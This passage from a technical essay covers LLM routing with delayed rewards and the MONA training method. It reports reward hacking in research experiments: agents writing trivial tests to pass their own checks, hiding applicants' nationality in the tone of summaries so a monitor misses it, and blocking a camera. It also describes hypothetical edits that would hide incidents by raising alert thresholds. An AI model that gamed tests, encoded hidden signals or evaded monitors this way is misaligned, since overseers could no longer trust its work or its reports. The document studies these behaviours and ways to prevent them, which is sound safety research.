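| 1,000 | 3,583 | 673 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 214 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 74 |

With results for only the chosen model, going from 5,000 to 20,000 verdicts cut regret by about a third, less than the half that the bound suggests. With results for all six models, the same increase cut regret by about two thirds. Scoring all six models on 1,000 tasks takes 6,000 scores, but it led to less than half the regret of scoring only the chosen model on 20,000 tasks.

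This favours automated checks. A team can run six models on the same task in separate containers and test all six solutions. But it is unlikely to ask a maintainer to review six versions of every change, and it can merge only one. Reviews and production outcomes therefore mostly provide the feedback described in the middle column.

The router in these experiments could also request a verdict on an earlier task, choosing the one that would reduce its uncertainty most. With 10,000 single results, its regret was 1,839, compared with 2,538 when it could request verdicts only on the current task. A team could do the same with late outcomes by choosing which month-old changes an engineer should investigate. The team would have to choose them by their features, because investigating only the changes that caused trouble would make every model look worse than it is.

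### When rework reverses the choice

Suppose the shop's router chooses between two models, with a change that passes the tests worth 1. The figures are illustrative.

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 80% | 85% |
| Price per task | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Value on tests alone | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Passed changes that later need rework | 12% | 4% |
| Value if rework costs 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

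On tests alone, the cheap model has the higher value because the strong model's extra passes don't cover its higher price. Counting rework reverses the ranking, with values of 0.80 × 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.684 for the cheap model and 0.85 × 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.716 for the strong one. The strong model ranks higher only when rework costs more than about half of what a passing change is worth.

Rework follows 9.6% of all the cheap model's tasks and 3.4% of the strong model's. Detecting this gap takes about 240 tasks per model, by the formula used earlier for incident rates, and each task must be followed until rework can no longer appear. At two tasks an hour, the router assigns those 480 tasks in ten days. If rework can take 30 days to appear, the comparison takes 40 days. When new models arrive every six weeks, the router has two days to use the result before the next arrival.

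Showing that the strong model is worth its price takes more data than showing that the models differ in rework. Their total values differ by 0.032 per task, and detecting that to the same standard takes about 2,700 tasks per model. But a router can make a sensible choice with weaker evidence. After 240 tasks per model, the strong model comes out ahead about 80% of the time when the totals include rework, but about 20% of the time on test results alone. After 2,700 tasks, it would almost never come out ahead on tests alone, so a router that relies on them becomes more likely to choose the wrong model as it collects more results.

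### What past logs leave out

A company that already uses several models has logs of which model handled each task and how the task turned out. These logs are easy to obtain, and even the outcomes that take a long time to appear are already known. But someone chose the model for each task, usually giving the hard tasks to the strong model.

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard tasks. The cheap model handled 900 of the easy tasks and 100 of the hard ones, and the strong model handled the rest. The cheap model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and the strong model on 97% and 70%. Overall, the cheap model succeeded on 90.5% of its logged tasks and the strong model on 72.7%, although the strong model is better at both kinds of task. If easy and hard tasks are weighted equally, the cheap model's success rate is 72.5% and the strong model's is 83.5%.

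Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, correct for this with a "doubly robust" estimate. It starts from a predicted result r̂ for model t on task x. If the logs show that t handled the task with actual result y, it adds a correction:

estimate = r̂ + (y − r̂) / P(t was chosen for x)

Suppose the cheap model's predicted success rate on a hard task is 0.6, and the model had a 10% chance of getting the task. If it got the task and succeeded, the estimate is 0.6 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.6. If it got the task and failed, the estimate is −5.4, and if another model got the task, the estimate stays at 0.6. If the true success rate is 50%, these estimates average 0.5, which corrects the prediction. The average is right if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, but a few extreme values make it noisy.

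The method also assumes that every model had some chance of getting every kind of task, and that nothing missing from the record affected both the choice of model and the result. The second assumption is doubtful when developers choose the model themselves. For example, a developer may pick a stronger model because earlier changes to the same code broke it, a reason that won't be in the log.

A router that always picks the model with the best estimate breaks the first assumption. To satisfy it, the router has to send some tasks at random to the model it rates lower. Collecting 240 results for that model takes 500 days if the router sends it 1% of tasks, and 50 days if it sends 10%. Even if the model is worse by 0.032 per task, the team loses the equivalent of only about eight passing changes over those 240 tasks. The larger risk is that one of the tasks stops the checkout. A team can limit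 experiments to work that is easy to undo, but then the router learns little about how the model performs on other work.

Predictions can replace some of this exploration. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor to estimate the reward some of the other models would have received on each task. Accurate predictions lower the algorithm's regret bound, but large errors can outweigh the benefit. A second algorithm in the paper therefore runs an ordinary bandit alongside the one that uses predictions, and shifts towards whichever performs better.

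### When models change

Results also go out of date when a provider updates a model without renaming it. The router in *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) multiplies the weight of its past results by 0.997 for every new task, so a result loses half its weight after about 230 tasks and 95% after 1,000. If the router uses two models equally, its effective sample size is about 330 results for each. In the example above, that many results are enough to detect the difference in rework but far too few to detect the difference in total value.

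Gradually discounting old evidence works poorly when rewards arrive late. ParetoBandit stores each task's features so that it can use a reward that arrives hours later, and it adds that reward at full weight. A result that arrived three weeks late, for an old version of the model, would therefore count as new evidence. If the router instead reduced the weight according to the task's age, only about 5% of it would remain.

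Taberner-Miller tested the router in simulations where a language model scored every answer immediately. When one model's quality dropped by about 18%, the router cut that model's share of tasks from 71% to 50%. The model's quality later recovered, but its share had risen only to 54% by the end of the test. The router gets few results from a model it avoids, so it is slow to detect that the model has improved.

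The router gave each new model 20 tasks regardless of its estimates. In all 80 trials, it adopted a good, cheap newcomer within about 142 tasks, and it rejected a bad one every time. The shop's router would handle 142 tasks in three days, so it would adopt or reject a new model on early signals long before the next month-end billing job. Taberner-Miller lists the cost of trying new models on live traffic as a limitation.

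### What deployed routers learn from

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were measurably correct. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance within days of the launch, and many people blamed the router.

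In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to cost. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but that fewer people used ChatGPT each day. Both explanations may be true. If slow answers drove people away, comparing the responses given to those who stayed would not have shown this.

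Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router, and OpenAI has since extended automatic model selection to other products. *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's Dots agents would choose a model for each task and could combine several on one task. Combining models makes it harder to attribute a late outcome to one of them.

Copilot's first automatic mode selected models by availability, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection for Copilot in VS Code in public preview* (2025). GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes a later version that also considers the task. GitHub trained it by scoring a weaker and a stronger model's responses to the same requests, so it learned from both models' results on each request instead of just one. Copilot switches models only at the start of a conversation or after summarising its earlier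 turns, because switching at other times wastes stored computation. Limiting switches also makes it easier to trace a result to one model.

Cursor's router learns from how users respond to its agent. The company collected hundreds of thousands of turns from real conversations and judged each by what the user did next, counting a move to another task as a success, as it does when it evaluates its agent (O'Keefe and Volkov, *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*). One part of the router predicts whether the user will be satisfied and sends turns that look easy to a cheap model. Users reacted well to 96% of the turns it rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely.

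For harder turns, the router compares models by type of work. It considers a more expensive model only if there is roughly 75% confidence that it does better than the cheap one. A model that is no better would meet that threshold about a quarter of the time. The threshold is low, but a bad routing choice is easy to reverse, and Cursor tests the complete policy on live traffic before release. O'Keefe and Volkov report that users were more satisfied with one mode than with the Fable model, at 68% lower cost.

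In the worked example, this router would probably prefer the cheap model, because users tend to move on once they see passing tests, and the rework appears later. O'Keefe and Volkov describe continuous updates and learning from production outcomes as future plans.

One small example of adding later signals comes from Bob, an autonomous AI agent that blogs about its own development. Bob grades its work sessions and uses bandits to choose models and tools. According to *Beyond Commit Counting* (Bob, 2026), the grades used to depend mostly on the number of commits, so a session spent reviewing code looked worthless. A merged pull request now counts as 1.5 commits, a submitted one as 1.2 and a repaired CI failure as 0.8. In a very small test, the new grades ranked five good sessions above five bad ones. However, a session still gets most of a merge's credit for submitting a pull request that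 nobody has reviewed.

Bob (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, adds penalties for problems that an automated reviewer finds later, with the penalty for a security problem six times that for a style problem. The total is capped at 0.15 per pull request, so three unresolved security problems receive the same penalty as ten. Because the review may arrive during a different session, Bob applies the penalty to the category of work, such as "code" or "infrastructure". That can help Bob choose what to work on, but a router that used this method would penalise every model that writes code for one model's mistakes.

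## Whether an agent should be rewarded for distant consequences

A router that learns from a month-old incident still learns about one choice at a time. A company training an agent could instead credit each action with everything that happens afterwards, including the results of the agent's later work. People call both slow rewards, but an agent learns different things from each.

### Delay and reach

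A reward's reach is how much of what follows an action counts towards that action's reward, and it is separate from the reward's delay. If a reviewer judges a single edit two days after the agent made it, the reward comes late but has a short reach. A reward summed over a month of work has a long reach, because an edit on the first day gets credit for rewards earned on the last. A reward can also have a long reach without a long delay, as when a program plays a quick game of Go against itself and the win counts towards every move the winning side made.

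*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah on a training method of that name, describes two ways to train an agent to take the future into account. The trainer can predict how useful an action will be later and include that prediction in the action's reward, so training favours only plans that somebody expected to work. Alternatively, the training algorithm can credit earlier steps with the total reward from later ones, which favours whatever scored highly, even if nobody understands why.

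A reward can also depend on a late outcome without giving the agent a reason to influence it. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to forecast events and rewards each forecast by how the event turned out. The forecast doesn't cause the event, so the model can raise its reward only by forecasting better. A coding agent's edits, by contrast, can affect both whether an incident happens and whether anyone records it.

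### The argument for the latest outcome

The argument for training on outcomes is that people want software that works for its users, and later signals are closer to that goal, so developers should train on the latest signal available. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, draws on an essay by Silver and Sutton to make a related argument that rewards based on human preferences limit an agent's ability to go beyond what people already know. A health assistant could instead learn from its user's physiological signals, and a scientific agent from the results of experiments.

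People want good outcomes, but they also care how an agent achieves them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the blog post, describes a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for the profit it makes with a computer and discovers that it can make money by sending phishing emails with ransomware. The agent's owners would not want profit made this way.

Later signals aren't always closer to what people want. For example, Codex and Devin ranked in opposite orders on reverts and on later repairs. The agent also takes more actions before a later signal arrives, so it has more opportunities to interfere with the measurement.

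An agent may learn very little from even an accurate outcome if the task is long. *h1* (2025) models a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes 35% of ten-step tasks but only 0.5% of 50-step tasks. Eight attempts at a 50-step task have a 96% chance of all failing, in which case the agent learns nothing from the group-comparison method. In the paper's simplified model, starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them takes exponentially fewer attempts than training on the long task directly. Rare incidents cause the opposite problem, because nearly every attempt looks like a success.

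Training on final results can still work when tasks take many steps. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used only the outcome of each task to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The model reached the top of the benchmark's leaderboard, and the same approach improved software repair. The method works by finding attempts with different outcomes to compare and by limiting how far the policy drifts. This is good evidence for rewarding distant consequences in a well-defined environment, but it is not much evidence about outcomes that take weeks to arrive.

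### How MONA limits reach

The main objection to rewarding distant consequences is that it can teach an agent plans its overseers don't understand and wouldn't approve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that rewarding only the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained. It lists Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) as one remedy.

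Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed MONA to optimise each step separately. At step i, the two methods maximise

ordinary training: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the reward for the step itself, and γ again sets how much weight later rewards get. Aᵢ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without observing what the step eventually leads to.

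Suppose an agent at the online shop also maintains the alerts, and its reward for a month's work falls by 10 for every recorded incident. It could raise the number of failed payments needed to trigger an alert. Ordinary training would credit that edit with the penalties it avoided later in the month. Under MONA, the edit would earn only its immediate reward and the reviewer's approval. To discourage it, the reviewer would only have to consider the edit less useful than the alternatives, even without recognising that it hides incidents.

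Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent an incentive to influence the current step's state, reward and approval, but not those of later steps. The agent can therefore still gain by making a bad step look good, which they call single-step reward hacking. They argue that this is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over several steps.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In the most relevant experiment for coding agents, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second language model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but its instructions included nothing about whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

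The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the test-writing step.

The rating of the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. The figures below are illustrative and leave out the smaller penalties.

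| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Share of them that the code passes | 70% | 100% |
| Credit for writing them, ordinary training | 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 | 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 |
| Credit for writing them, MONA | 0.09 | 0.08 |

After about 500 updates, the agent with ordinary training was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent's code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

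MONA's success here depends partly on how the second model rated the tests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) interviews Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, and points out that a rater checking only correctness would score trivial and thorough tests equally. Under MONA, the model's existing habits would then determine which kind it wrote. Lindner thinks the rater they used also slightly favoured more comprehensive tests, and says the team didn't try one that checked correctness alone.

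The final reward in this experiment was also a poor measure of the work. If the separate tests had determined the reward for the code, the agent would have gained nothing by writing easy tests. The experiment therefore shows the danger of passing a faulty reward back to earlier steps, but it is not evidence against training on an accurate outcome.

### What MONA gives up

A second experiment shows the loss of reward more clearly. An agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

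The MONA agent reached roughly that limit. The ordinarily trained agent exceeded it by learning to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor for such references almost never detected. Changing only the applicant's nationality sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but not the MONA agent's. The extra reward that the MONA agent missed here came from behaviour the designers didn't want.

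MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people don't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think it would have made it difficult or impossible to learn a move like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts at first and later proved brilliant. Filan doubts that this move is a good example, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. But Filan agrees that people couldn't immediately judge some of the openings that Go programs invented.

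The agent can still become better than its overseer, because judging a proposed step is often easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after the step, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. To measure how much performance MONA loses, Filan suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpasses that player.

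### When the overseer's forecast is wrong

The shop's reviewer approved the new index, so MONA would have reinforced the edit that later contributed to the billing failure. Liang and colleagues found the same weakness in ratings given before the outcome is known. Hindsight is meant to correct flattery, which Farquhar and colleagues classify as a single-step problem. They would rather address it with better oversight, because hindsight can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

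Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan applications. In one version, they based approval for each summary on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary, even though MONA optimised only one step at a time. An approval model trained on production outcomes, like the surrogates discussed earlier, could allow the same behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude step rewards worked out backwards from outcomes.

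People can still apply what they learn from an incident to later approvals. After the billing failure, the shop's reviewers would know to ask which scheduled jobs write to a table before approving an index on it. Future agents would then learn from the reviewers' better forecasts. This is slower than penalising the original edit, but the lesson comes from someone who understands it.

A better forecaster isn't always safer. Filan cites Richard Ngo's argument that an agent can exploit the future an overseer imagines, much as it can exploit a real outcome. This is dangerous when the overseer correctly predicts a high reward but doesn't notice that the agent will earn it in a bad way. A prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, could have this problem. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high loan score, and a reward based on their prediction would encourage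 the trick. Lindner agrees that this can happen, but expects that overseers will usually either miss the hack or recognise it as bad.

### Later tests of the idea

The most direct follow-up uses another of the original environments, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees the box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score again. Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent became more likely to block the camera as they let it plan over more steps.

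*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with the overseer's approval coming from a trained model. In the original data, 91.5% of runs with ordinary training ended in reward hacking and 7.7% in the intended behaviour. With MONA and a perfect overseer, these figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other hacking. The best resulting agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

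This is weak evidence that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The low success rate could come from too little training, poor approval or both.

*RLAnything* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that judging individual steps doesn't have to reduce performance. On computer-use tasks, an agent trained with a model that scored each action and its likely future influence did better than one trained on final outcomes checked by human-written programs. This was not a test of MONA, and the system also kept improving the scoring model.

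In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they considered the danger limited. They recommended better monitoring first. Reward hacking has since become a more practical concern. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reports that modern agents often cheat, for example by writing code that satisfies only the tests or by exploiting the tests themselves. Some of this cheating takes a single step, and MONA wouldn't prevent it.

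### When each approach makes sense

Real outcomes can expose cheating that a simulated reward misses. For example, anyone who used the sorting function from the test-writing experiment would soon notice that it didn't sort. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) considers results from the environment stronger evidence than a model's confidence or agreement among its answers, because those results don't come from the model itself. Cursor similarly says that real users object to unhelpful work.

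But users and evaluators can object only to what they see. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) argues that agents can deceive evaluators who look mainly at final results rather than at the agent's actions and their side effects. In its experiments, adding a monitor helped even when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

Rewarding an agent for distant consequences therefore makes most sense when the agent can't alter the measurement, failures do little harm and can be undone, and unexpected strategies are valuable. Making a program faster in an isolated container is a good example, as long as the agent can't change the timer or the correctness tests. A router can also learn from late outcomes with relatively little risk of this kind, because it only chooses between models and has few ways to set up a later hack.

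It is better to reward an agent only for the near-term consequences of its actions when it can change the alerts or tests that determine its later reward, or when one failure could do serious damage. In both cases, somebody must be able to judge the individual steps. If nobody can and the outcome is also easy to manipulate, neither near-term nor distant consequences provide a trustworthy reward, and it is safer to restrict what the agent can do.

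Trainers can also adjust the length of a step. For example, a trainer could judge an agent's approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. At the shop, a pull request might be a sensible step for ordinary code, because a reviewer can read it and the team can revert it. A change to the payment alerts would need a shorter step.
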